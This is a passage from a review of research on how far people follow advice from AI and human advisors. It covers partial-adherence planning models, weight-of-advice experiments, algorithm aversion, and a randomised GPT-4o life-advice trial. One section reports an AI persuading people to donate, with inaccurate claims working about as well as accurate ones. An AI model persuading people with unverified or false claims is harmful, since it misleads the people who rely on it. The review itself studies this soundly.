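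Their main example has five situations, which can represent a choice Daniel faces. He never sent his angry letter, and his employer now offers a small payment to anyone who leaves. The advisor's plan is for him to take the payment, work out his notice and apply for jobs every morning, which will get him a job as good as his current one. If he leaves and doesn't apply, he will be out of work. Daniel tends to put off unpleasant tasks when nobody is waiting for them, so he would not apply if he left and went back to his usual habits.

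His baseline behaviour is to stay, attend his annual review and keep his job. The advisor's plan also includes an instruction to skip the review if he stays. In this invented firm, skipping it would get him dismissed. Nothing prompts software that assumes full adherence to correct this bad instruction, because somebody who follows the whole plan never stays.

Having a job is worth 1 in each period, and being out of work is worth 0. Each period counts half as much as the one before. The first two periods are the same whatever Daniel does, apart from the payment, so they count as zero. A job from the third period onwards is then worth 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 and so on, which adds up to 0.5. The payment is worth 0.1 and comes in the second period, so it counts as 0.05. Daniel has two chances to follow or ignore the advisor, which makes four possible paths:

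| What Daniel does | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves, then applies for jobs | θ² | 0.55 |
| Leaves, then puts off applying | θ(1 − θ) | 0.05 |
| Stays, then skips the review | (1 − θ)θ | 0 |
| Stays, then attends the review | (1 − θ)² | 0.50 |

If he ignores the advisor completely, he gets 0.50, and if he follows it completely, he gets 0.55. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding them up gives his average result:

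average value = 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95)

At θ = 0.5 each path has a probability of one quarter, and the average is 0.275, little more than half of what Daniel would get with no advisor. The plan works only if he completes it, so following half of it does not give him about half of the benefit.

Daniel's average is below 0.50 whenever θ is between 0 and 0.95. Even at θ = 0.9, which would be remarkable adherence in most trials, he averages 0.455. His average falls as adherence rises from 0 to 0.475, then rises. A redesign of the advisor that raised adherence from 20% to 40% would look like progress, but it would lower his average from 0.35 to 0.28.

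Some of this harm comes from the bad instruction about the review. Suppose that the advisor instead tells Daniel to attend the review if he has stayed, which he would do anyway. The third path in the table is then worth 0.50, and the average becomes:

average value = 0.5 + 0.5θ(θ − 0.9)

At θ = 0.5 this gives 0.40, which is better than 0.275 but still worse than no advice. The break-even point drops from 0.95 to 0.90. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give formulas for both numbers. Adherence must be at least 0.95 for the advice with the bad instruction to do no harm, and a careful advisor should recommend leaving when adherence is above 0.90.

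### The same adherence rate with a different result

The calculation assumes that Daniel decides afresh at each step whether to follow the plan, as if tossing a weighted coin. But 50% adherence could also mean that half of the people like him follow the whole plan and the other half ignore it, a case Grand-Clément and Pauphilet consider in an appendix. Nobody then gets stuck halfway, so the average is midway between 0.50 and 0.55, or 0.525. In this case, the plan that is best under full adherence is also the best one to recommend at any level of adherence.

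The same measured rate of 50% can therefore accompany either a small gain (0.525) or a loss of nearly half (0.275). To tell the two apart, a trial has to record which steps each person carried out and in what order. An average over all recommendations, or a count of how many people followed "most" of them, omits this information.

The coin-tossing assumption is probably too pessimistic for a plan like Daniel's, since someone who has just quit his job has a strong reason to look for another. It seems more realistic for diets or exercise programmes, which people often quit after a few weeks. Still, the people most likely to stop halfway may also be those whose old habits would work worst for them in the new situation.

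### How large the loss can be

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss from ignoring partial adherence has no upper limit. For any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, and any size of loss, there is a decision problem in which advice that would be best under full adherence leaves the person worse off than her baseline by at least that amount.

Their proof uses the same five situations and changes only how much the future counts. Write λ (lambda) for the weight of each period relative to the one before, which was 0.5 for Daniel. The loss compared with the baseline is:

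loss = 2θ × λ² ÷ (1 − λ) × (break-even level − θ)

As λ approaches 1, the middle term grows without limit and the break-even level rises towards 1. Anyone with θ below 1 therefore ends up below the break-even level, and their loss grows without limit. The payment for leaving comes once, but being out of work lasts for ever, and it matters more the further ahead Daniel looks. At θ = 0.9, he loses 0.045 when λ is 0.5, about 17.6 when it is 0.99, and about 180 when it is 0.999. Full adherence would never gain him more than 0.1.

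The loss grows as λ rises, but so does the value of keeping his job. Dividing the loss by this baseline value gives 2θ × (break-even level − θ), which is always less than one half. So in this example, partial adherence can never leave Daniel with less than half the value he would have had by keeping his job. A larger proportional loss requires a worse trap, such as a debt that keeps growing. The theorem shows that high adherence alone cannot guarantee safety, but it does not establish how often real plans contain traps.

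The losses in their simulations were much smaller. One simulated a patient with five levels of illness and three possible drug doses. Under full adherence, the best advice was a low dose at the two mildest levels and a high dose at the other three. Advice that ignored partial adherence fell up to 6.5% short of the achievable result if the usual habit was always to give a low dose, at most 1% short if it was a medium dose, and almost no distance short if it was a high dose. In a simulation of when to repair a machine, the loss reached 13.3% for an operator whose habit was never to repair.

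These figures compare the usual advice with the best advice for each level of adherence, on simplified problems, so they don't predict losses in hospitals or factories. They do show that the harm from following only part of a plan depends heavily on the person's baseline behavior, so someone whose old habits are safe can follow half of a plan without much harm.

### When ignoring the advice helps

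Grand-Clément and Pauphilet get the opposite result by changing one number. Suppose that leaving and not applying, or staying and skipping the review, puts Daniel in a situation twice as good as having a job. Perhaps he has a business idea he would work on if he were neither applying for jobs nor working at his old one. The four paths in the table are then worth 0.55, 1.05, 1.00 and 0.50.

At θ = 0.5, the average is 0.775, which is higher than for following the plan completely (0.55) or ignoring it (0.50). The mixture does better because the advisor was right that Daniel should leave and Daniel was right about what to do next.

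This can happen only if both the advice and the baseline have faults. If the advisor had known about the business, it would have told Daniel to leave and start it, and full adherence would have given him 1.05. In practice, people do know things their advisors don't, such as Ruth's bad knee. The model treats both her refusal to walk and someone else's laziness as a failure to follow advice, which occurs with probability 1 − θ. This keeps the mathematics simple and requires no theory of why people override advice, but it also means that the advisor never treats an override as evidence that its advice was wrong.

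### Choosing advice for someone who will not always follow it

An advisor that knows θ can allow for it. The calculation works backwards from the end of the plan. Having a job forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 when it starts, and half that, or 1, one period earlier. So if Daniel has stayed and attends his review, his position is worth 1.

If he has left, he has the payment of 0.1, and he will apply for jobs with probability θ. His position is then worth 0.1 + θ. The advisor should recommend leaving only if this is at least as good as staying:

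0.1 + θ ≥ 1, so θ ≥ 0.9

Below that level, the best advice is to stay, which gives 0.50, the same as with no advisor. For someone with an adherence of 0.5, the original plan would give only 0.275.

The same principle applies to longer plans. In each situation, the advisor picks the recommendation with the highest value, allowing for the chance that the person may not follow this recommendation or later ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that this is an ordinary planning problem with altered probabilities and rewards, so standard methods can solve it quickly.

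Advice chosen in this way never leaves the person worse off on average than her baseline, because the advisor can always recommend what she would do anyway. Higher adherence also never makes the result worse. If someone follows 80% of recommendations, the advisor could reproduce the behaviour of someone who follows 60% by recommending her usual action a quarter of the time, and it would do so only if that were better. Both properties depend on the advisor having the right facts about the person and sharing her goals, but the pension provider could use the same method to sell more of plan B.

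Often the advisor can give the same advice even if people don't always follow it. If today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options, as when choosing which of two films to watch, adherence changes how much good the advice does, but not which advice is best.

That changes if some recommendations are easier to follow than others, which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet allow for in an extension. Suppose an hour's walk would do Ruth 6 units of good and a 15-minute walk would do her 2. If she would follow advice to take the longer walk 20% of the time and advice to take the shorter one 80% of the time, recommending the longer walk does her 1.2 units of good on average and recommending the shorter one does her 1.6. The advisor should therefore recommend the shorter walk, even though the longer one is better for her.

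The advisor also won't have an exact value for θ. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that an advisor given only a range for θ gets the best worst-case result by planning for the lowest value in that range. Suppose that Daniel's adherence is somewhere between 0.85 and 0.95. An advisor planning for 0.85 recommends that he stay. This advice forgoes a gain of about 0.024 if his adherence is actually 0.95, and avoids a loss of about 0.021 if it is 0.85. Someone who cared about the average rather than the worst case might reasonably choose differently.

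Knowing the baseline is a harder problem. The advisor needs to predict what Daniel would do after leaving his job, but he has never left one, so his records can't show it. In this example, the danger comes entirely from a habit nobody has observed. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet handle an uncertain baseline by planning for the worst behaviour within a plausible set, but somebody still has to decide which behaviours are plausible.

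### Learning adherence from behaviour

Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, drop the assumption that the advisor knows θ from the start. Their algorithm estimates θ as the share of recommendations followed so far. If Daniel has followed 7 of 10 recommendations and then follows the next one, the estimate rises from 0.70 to 8 ÷ 11, or about 0.73.

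At the same time, the algorithm learns which recommendations are good. Q-learning, the method that they adapt, keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation, and corrects the entry a little after each new experience. In the ordinary version, the correction assumes that the best available action will come next. Faros and colleagues replace this with a weighted average:

target = reward now + λ × [θ × value of the best next action + (1 − θ) × value of the usual next action]

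The algorithm moves the old entry part of the way towards this target. In Daniel's case, applying for jobs after he has left is worth 1.1 and putting it off is worth 0.1. With θ estimated at 0.70, the entry for leaving settles at 0.5 × (0.70 × 1.1 + 0.30 × 0.1) = 0.40. The entry for staying is 0.50, so the algorithm recommends that he stay. Under ordinary Q-learning, the entry for leaving would be 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55, and the recommendation would be to leave. If Daniel's record improved to 96 out of 100, the new algorithm's entry for leaving would be 0.53, and it would also recommend leaving.

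Faros and colleagues prove that the table converges to the correct values, given enough experience. The proof requires a finite number of situations, bounded rewards, and corrections that shrink at a suitable rate. It also assumes that θ stays constant, that the person's usual action in any given situation is always the same, and that the advisor already knows that action. They demonstrate the method on a problem of managing stock.

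A shop restocks its shelves every week, so an algorithm can learn by trial and error. Daniel can't resign the hundreds of times the algorithm would need for its table to converge. An advisor could pool the experience of many users, but it would then learn how people like Daniel behave on average, and it needs to know how likely he is to follow through.

Using a single value of θ can also be misleading. Suppose Daniel follows 96 of 100 recommendations, nearly all of them reminders to drink water or go to bed. The algorithm would treat him as equally likely to follow advice to apply for jobs every morning. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet let adherence differ between situations, which would fix this, but the advisor would need separate evidence about how Daniel behaves when he is out of work.

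They also note that adherence may change as people come to trust the advisor more or less, and they doubt that anyone could solve a realistic model in which advice and trust affect each other. Another difficulty is that the advisor learns nothing about adherence when it recommends what the person would have done anyway. If a cautious advisor tells Daniel to keep his job and he keeps it, the advisor can't tell whether he followed its advice. It might therefore never detect that he had become more likely to follow advice.

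### Paying for one step of a plan

Both kinds of model apply when a controller rewards only part of a plan. Suppose Daniel's employer, which wants people to leave, also controls the advisor. In the version where the advisor tells him to attend the review if he stays, a starting adherence of 0.5 gives an average of 0.40.

If the employer adds a bonus just large enough to make everyone in Daniel's position leave, but half of them still put off applying for jobs, the average (excluding the bonus) falls to 0.30. A bonus for applying would instead raise the average. If half left and everyone who left applied, it would be 0.525, which is better than having no advisor.

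The employer can easily see who has resigned, but not who is writing applications at home, so the harmful bonus is also the easier one to run. It would look successful too. The share of recommendations that people carried out would rise from 62.5% to 75%. (The first figure is above 50% because everyone who stays attends the review, as the advisor recommends.)

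## Laboratory experiments on how much people let advice move them

In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, a person either takes the recommended action or does what she usually does. But advice can also move people part of the way, as when Ruth plans to walk for 10 minutes, is advised to walk for 30, and settles on 16. Psychologists have measured partial shifts like this since the 1990s, mostly by asking people to estimate numbers.

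### A guess, some advice and a second guess

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, describe the usual experiment, which researchers call a judge-advisor system. A participant, the judge, first estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities. She then sees an advisor's estimate, which may come from another participant, an expert or an algorithm. Finally she gives a second estimate, sometimes with a bonus for accuracy. Her weight of advice is the fraction of the distance she moved:

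weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, and the advisor's estimate is 163. If she changes her answer to 149, she has moved 6 of the 20 pounds, so her weight of advice is 0.30. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. If she had first guessed 162 and then switched to 163, she would score 1 for moving a single pound. If her first guess had been 163, the formula would divide by zero.

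How far she ought to move depends on how good the advisor is. If she and the advisor are both typically wrong by 20 pounds, and their errors are independent, she does best by splitting the difference. If the advisor's typical error is only 10 pounds, she should move 80% of the way. The general formula is:

(error after advice)² = (1 − weight)² × (own error)² + weight² × (advisor's error)²

| Weight of advice | Typical error, equally good advisor | Typical error, advisor with half her error |
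|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 pounds | 20.0 pounds |
| 0.30 | 15.2 | 14.3 |
| 0.50 | 14.1 | 11.2 |
| 0.80 | 16.5 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

Moving only 30% of the way towards the advice costs her about a pound compared with the ideal when the advisor is as good as she is, such as another student. It costs her more than five pounds when the advisor is better, such as a good algorithm.

Bailey and colleagues combined 346 results from 129 independent datasets, covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. Low-quality advisors were typically described as "novices", and high-quality ones as experts or an average of many people's estimates. This description was the only feature that independently predicted how far people moved overall. Age, gender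 and how individualist the country was made no detectable difference. When the description was neutral, people moved further on questions that were uncertain or a matter of opinion.

These percentages reflect how good the advisor sounded. Bailey and colleagues point out that people can lose accuracy by giving too little weight to good advice with a poor label, or too much to bad advice with an impressive one. They finished collecting studies in early 2021, so their results predate ChatGPT.

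### Why people hold on to their own estimates

Researchers call this habit of favouring one's own estimate egocentric discounting. One explanation is that a judge knows the reasons for her own guess but usually sees only the advisor's number. This fits the finding that people take more advice when they say they know little or when the question is hard. Another explanation is that people fear a bad tip from a mediocre advisor more than they value a good tip, so they treat mediocre and poor advisors alike. The small gap between 32% and 37% is consistent with that. Some people may also want to decide for themselves, or to keep a good opinion of their own judgement.

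Overconfidence is probably a large part of why people under-use advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied how people use AI predictions when checking facts. They conclude that people under-use AI more because they overrate their own information than because they underrate the AI. If the same is true of personal advice, a developer who advertises an advisor's accuracy is addressing the smaller of these two causes.

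### After the machine makes a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to play an admissions officer and predict how well real MBA students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same eight facts about each student that participants saw. Before the main task, one group made 15 predictions and saw how they turned out, another saw how the model's predictions turned out, and a third saw both. A fourth group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

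The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, and their own predictions $1.38. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same thing happened when people chose between the model and another participant. It also happened when the task was to rank US states by airline passengers, where people's error was nearly twice the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Even they tended to avoid it, although in one of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, the effect was small enough to be due to chance.

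People seemed to judge the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's results. Seeing their own results did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. High expectations of the model may explain some of this. In the larger airline experiment, participants who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly.

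This is algorithm aversion in its original form, in which people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. It would be a serious problem for Ruth's advisor, which will make some bad suggestions in a year of daily use. However, Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose between using the model for all ten students or for none, whereas Ruth can accept or ignore each suggestion separately.

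### The same number with a different label

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave everyone the same advice and changed only its stated source. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received an estimate of 163 pounds. He actually weighed 164. Some were told that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average of other people's estimates. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm. They repeated the comparison with predictions about song charts, predictions about whether one stranger would be attracted to another, and the same photograph.

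| Task | Weight of advice, "algorithm" | Weight of advice, "people" |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Position of songs in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A man's weight, with "another participant" as the human source | 0.50 | 0.35 |

People gave the algorithm more weight every time, even when the question was about romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and the researchers expected the opposite.

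None of these participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake, which removes most of the conflict with the 2015 experiments. In those experiments, as Logg and colleagues note, people without performance feedback either preferred the model or were indifferent. People are also less likely to choose an algorithm over their own judgement than over someone else's. In a replication of the airline task without feedback, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

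Logg and colleagues also found limits to people's willingness to follow algorithms. They tested 70 professionals who worked on US national security, many of whom made forecasts in their jobs. These professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm, and were less accurate than ordinary participants when it came from an algorithm. The accuracy comparison rests on three forecasts and could easily have come out differently with other events. In another experiment, 671 participants learned that the algorithm combined estimates from 314 other people. Logg and colleagues argue that participants should have adopted its answer outright, but the average weight given to it was only 0.34, compared with 0.24 for advice from one randomly chosen person.

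### When people would rather ask a human

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, covers 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for an answer tailored to the individual. People preferred AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27) and preferred humans otherwise (d = −0.50). The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual responses, so at 0.50 the average rating of a human would be higher than roughly 69% of the ratings of AI.

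Results vary widely around these averages. According to the meta-analysis's supplementary material, after eight outliers are removed, 80% of comparable new studies should give a d between −0.14 and 0.67 when both conditions hold. Some will therefore find aversion where the theory predicts appreciation. The included articles also date from 2022 or earlier, so participants were mostly reacting to scoring formulas, robots and imagined systems. People who now ask a chatbot about their health every week may think differently about how capable it is and how well it can tailor an answer.

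A second meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found no significant preference between human and AI advice when people only evaluated it. When they had to decide whether to accept a recommendation, they generally preferred the human's. For example, people rated health plans from AI just as highly but were more willing to adopt plans from a human. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision felt distant or had little personal relevance. This may be why Logg and colleagues' participants readily moved towards an algorithm's advice when estimating a stranger's weight, which had no effect on their own lives.

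On this evidence, Daniel would prefer a human's advice on whether to resign, because the decision is his own and he would want advice that fits his circumstances. But at eleven at night there may be no human to ask. In the British trial of GPT-4o, three quarters of those who received personal advice said they had followed it, and they weren't choosing between the chatbot and a counsellor. Experiments that offer both sources measure which one people prefer, but someone who prefers a human can still follow a chatbot's advice.

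### Making better use of good advice

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was small (0.23). Changes to the setting in which people met the algorithm had the largest effect (0.55). Capogrosso and colleagues suggest telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, or framing the task as more objective. Either could get more people to use a good advisor, but would work just as well for a bad one. Framing the task as more objective also seems wrong for Daniel, whose decision depends partly on what he values.

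Giving people some control has a better justification. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports from three studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Someone who can shift a forecast by at most 5 points can make it at most 5 points worse, which may be acceptable if she would otherwise have rejected the forecast. Ruth's advisor could suggest a walk of 20 to 40 minutes and let her pick the length.

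*The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) describes two experiments in which people forecast geopolitical events and decided whether to ask for advice. When they had to pay for advice, they asked more judiciously and gained more accuracy when they did ask. They tended to choose a source that combined humans and an algorithm when they could, but having that option did not make them more accurate. The source they chose also made no difference to how they revised their forecasts.

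Charging for advice can increase how much a person gains each time she asks but reduce her total gain. If she asks ten times when advice is free and gains 2 points each time, she gains 20 points. If a charge leads her to ask four times and gain 4 points each time, she gains 16, before subtracting what she paid. A charge makes more sense where unnecessary advice does harm, for instance by weakening a skill the person needs.

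Information about accuracy has had mixed effects. Bailey and colleagues found that people give more weight to advice with a label suggesting expertise, but in the 2015 experiments on aversion, accurate feedback led many people to avoid the better forecaster. Seeing results alone did not give people realistic expectations. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen the model's results still expected it to rank about 15 of the 50 states exactly right, more than twice the true number. Telling people in advance how often the advisor is wrong, and how often they would be wrong without it, might help.

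### Knowing something the algorithm doesn't

So far the judge and the advisor have mostly had the same facts. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, consider people who sometimes have information that the algorithm lacks. They propose that people tend towards "naïve advice-weighting", which means averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's, always using the same weight, whether or not they have valuable information of their own.

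Suppose Ruth's advisor suggests a 40-minute walk every day, while she would choose 20 minutes. The advisor is right except on days when her knee hurts, when 20 minutes is right, but the advisor has no information about her knee. If she always gives the advice a weight of 0.5, she walks for 30 minutes every day, which is too much when her knee hurts and too little when it doesn't. She should instead give the advice a weight of 0 when her knee hurts and 1 when it doesn't. If her knee hurt on half the days, her average weight would be 0.5 either way, so a researcher who reported only the average could not tell whether she was using her knowledge well or not at all.

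An average weight can also mislead when the advisor and the person share information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models someone who combines private information with an AI recommendation, possibly badly. In the model, the effect of AI assistance depends partly on how much the AI adds to what the person already knows. The paper also examines correlation neglect, the mistake of treating overlapping sources as independent.

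People can easily make this mistake with chatbots that give life advice, because most of a chatbot's information about a quarrel comes from one of the people in it. If Daniel describes how his manager betrayed him and the chatbot agrees that she behaved badly, he may count this as a second opinion, though it largely repeats his own. In the photograph example, averaging two equally good guesses cuts the typical error from 20 pounds to 14.1 if the guesses are independent, but only to 19.0 if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

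In their fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues favour letting the AI decide the cases where it is confident and having humans decide the uncertain ones with the AI's prediction in front of them. They find that showing people the prediction adds almost nothing to the gain from dividing the cases this way. A personal advisor leaves every decision to the user, so it can't adopt this policy. The nearest equivalent would be to recommend firmly when it has good grounds and otherwise ask what the user knows.

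### Estimates compared with decisions about one's own life

A man in a photograph has a true weight, so researchers can work out how far a participant should have moved their estimate toward the advice. They can't do this for Daniel's decision about resigning, because the right choice depends on how much he values his pride and his family's security, and advice might change those values as well as his beliefs. Resigning is also a yes-or-no choice, so he can't move partway toward the advice. Weight of advice could measure a change in how likely he thinks he is to find work, but that is only one part of the decision.

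The experiments also gave clearer feedback than personal decisions do. In the aversion experiments, people in the practice stage saw the correct answer after each prediction. If Daniel resigns and has a miserable year, he will never know whether staying would have been worse. He might blame the advisor when he was only unlucky, or put a bad result down to luck when the advice was poor. The laboratory finding that people turn away from an advisor after seeing its errors is therefore a poor guide to what they do when errors are hard to see.

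Participants could also change their estimates with almost no effort or risk. They only had to type a new number, and in the photograph experiment Logg and colleagues rewarded accurate answers with entry to a raffle for $10. Ruth could revise her estimate of the ideal walk from 10 minutes to 30, sincerely believe the new figure, and still not go for a walk.

### Conversations that changed what people gave away

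One set of persuasion experiments comes closer to testing choices that cost people money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 2,888 people held a short text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Some talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. Others talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. A control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic.

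Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21 pence per person, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. More people donated after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and those who donated gave more. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine, so the result shows the effect of the AI's messages without an AI label.

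Hackenburg and colleagues explored the reasons for the AI's advantage in three related experiments on political opinions. Several AI models were more persuasive than ordinary people, canvassers and elite debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had had extra coaching. The number of claims seems to explain much of the advantage, although slowing the AI also changed how people experienced the conversation.

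Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. This is worrying because people might follow a talkative advisor for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. Whoever controls the advisor could get people to follow its advice more just by having it write more.

Giving away part of a £1 windfall is still far easier than leaving a job or walking every evening. The AI was also pursuing the researchers' aim of raising money, and nobody measured whether the donors were better off. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 in September 2026, about four and a half months later, they detected no effect on giving from the earlier conversation with either the AI or the canvassers. The effect on political attitudes faded more slowly. Among participants who answered again after 5 to 10 months,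 the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A personal advisor can return to the subject every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

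## Randomised trials of chatbots that give life advice or emotional support

People in the donation experiment could immediately act on what they had heard by giving up part of a £1 bonus. Advice about a job or a marriage takes longer to act on. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial of GPT-4o, which began in July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues waited two to three weeks before asking people what they had done.

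### One conversation about health, work or relationships

Each of the 2,302 participants chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it. The health questions covered whether they got too little exercise, for example, and the careers questions covered whether they felt badly treated by their line manager. The trial then randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation.

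GPT-4o gave advice in eight groups, and the researchers varied three parts of its instructions. Some versions had only a general instruction to keep the user safe, while others had a long list of rules, such as checking whether a suggestion might be unsuitable for the user. Some could offer any advice, as a good friend would, while others had to suggest specific steps, such as building a habit. Half the versions also received the user's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers to the 16 questions. The ninth group was the control group, which talked about hobbies.

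About nine in ten of GPT-4o's messages in the advice groups contained a suggestion, and the instruction to be specific raised that share by only about 2 percentage points. The trial found no effect of specific instructions on adherence, but with such a small difference between the groups, it was very unlikely to detect one. Even in the hobby group, where GPT-4o had no instruction to give advice, about four in ten messages contained a suggestion.

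A smaller model checked each GPT-4o message before participants saw it, and if it classified the message as harmful, GPT-4o had to write another. A later manual review found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of messages. Without the filter, 22 people, or about 1%, would have seen at least one such message. The long list of safety rules did not detectably lower the rate. These figures depend on what counts as harmful, and the professionals whose ratings trained the filter often disagreed about how harmful a piece of advice was.

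### What a 75% adherence rate means

At follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but so did 59.5% of the hobby group.

There are several possible reasons why people who chatted about gardening or guitars so often said they had followed the advice. Hobby advice is usually easy to follow, since someone who hears about a podcast can try it that evening. The trial counted each person as either having followed the advice or not, so someone who tried one suggestion out of ten could count as having followed it. Some people would have done the same thing without the chatbot. Others probably said yes because it seemed polite in a study that was paying them.

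All of this could inflate the figure for personal advice too. In the extreme case, if every yes in the hobby group was false and the same share of the advice groups would have said yes regardless of what they did, the trial would be evidence of real adherence for only about 16 people in 100. The true figure is probably well above that, because many people surely did try the podcast, but 75% looks more like an upper limit than a best estimate.

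Participants were more likely to say they had followed advice that had surprised them, which counts against the idea that they mostly reported things they would have done anyway. Religious people, younger people and experienced chatbot users also reported higher adherence. None of these comparisons was randomised, so they can't show what caused the differences.

People with moderately serious problems were the most likely to follow the advice. Those who called their problem very severe were the least likely, but 62% of them still did. People were also no less likely to follow the advice when the recommended action was more consequential, harder to reverse or more time-consuming. Luettgau and colleagues take this as a warning that people don't rely less on chatbots when the stakes are higher.

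The warning is reasonable, but most participants brought fairly low-stakes problems. For a severe problem, the safest advice is often to see a doctor, and a 62% rate of following that advice might be too low rather than too high. If Daniel had taken part and followed a suggestion to talk to his manager, we would still know little about whether he would resign because a chatbot told him to.

### Followers felt better before they had acted

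Straight after the 20-minute conversation, well-being was 0.09 lower in the advice groups than in the hobby group. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02.

The score combines 90 questionnaire items on mood, anxiety, sleep, work, relationships and physical symptoms. Scores of this type usually have a standard deviation (the typical spread between people) of about 1, so both gaps are small. At follow-up, the range of uncertainty was −0.07 to 0.04, so advice probably did not improve general well-being much more than the hobby chat did. However, a narrow benefit could fail to show up in such a broad score. If Daniel took advice on getting his project back, and it worked, only a few of his 90 answers might change.

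In the advice groups, people who followed the chatbot's suggestions ended up 0.11 ahead of those who didn't. In the hobby group, the gap was 0.17. If people benefited from acting on advice about a real problem, the gap should have been larger in the advice groups.

The timing is even harder to reconcile with a causal reading. People who later reported following the advice were already ahead straight after the conversation, before anyone had a chance to act, by 0.05 in the advice groups and 0.13 in the hobby group. That early lead was nearly half of the final gap in the advice groups and about three quarters of it in the hobby group. Perhaps a good conversation lifts people's mood and also makes them more willing to act. Or some people may give more cheerful answers to every question, including the one about whether they took the advice.

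When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, people who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. The difference was nearly the same for personal advice (1.00) and hobby advice (0.98).

An average can hide harm to a few people, so the trial also counted those whose symptoms of depression or anxiety became clearly worse. About 6–8% of each group did, with no detectable differences between groups. Since everybody talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show how many would have got worse without one.

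### What personal data added

Giving GPT-4o the participant's personal data raised reported adherence from 73.6% to 77.7%. Neither of the other two changes had a detectable effect. The uncertainty range for the increase was 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero.

The comparison was also a limited test of personalisation, because every version of the advisor received the question the participant wanted to discuss and the participant's answer to it, and participants could add anything else during the conversation. A chatbot that keeps a record of hundreds of earlier conversations would have much more information about the user. Luettgau and colleagues therefore suggest that personalisation could have a larger effect in ordinary use, which is plausible, but their trial did not test it.

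Well-being at follow-up was 0.05 points higher with personal data than without. This is unlikely to be because more people followed the advice. If the whole gain came from the extra 4.1 people in every 100 who did, each would have gained about 1.2 points (0.05 ÷ 0.041), roughly ten times the difference in well-being between followers and non-followers. The advice may have suited people better whether or not they counted as following it, people may have felt better understood, or the result may be partly luck. Even with this gain, the personalised groups were only level with people who had talked about their hobbies.

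A trial with repeated daily conversations, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), found no effect of personalisation on psychological and social health. An advisor with more data about Ruth may therefore not make her feel better, even if she is slightly more likely to follow its advice.

### Six weeks with a well-being app

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested an app called Flourish on 486 undergraduates at three US colleges in autumn 2024. The researchers gave the treatment group access to the app for six weeks and asked them to use it at least two days a week. The control group was on a waiting list and had only their colleges' existing support.

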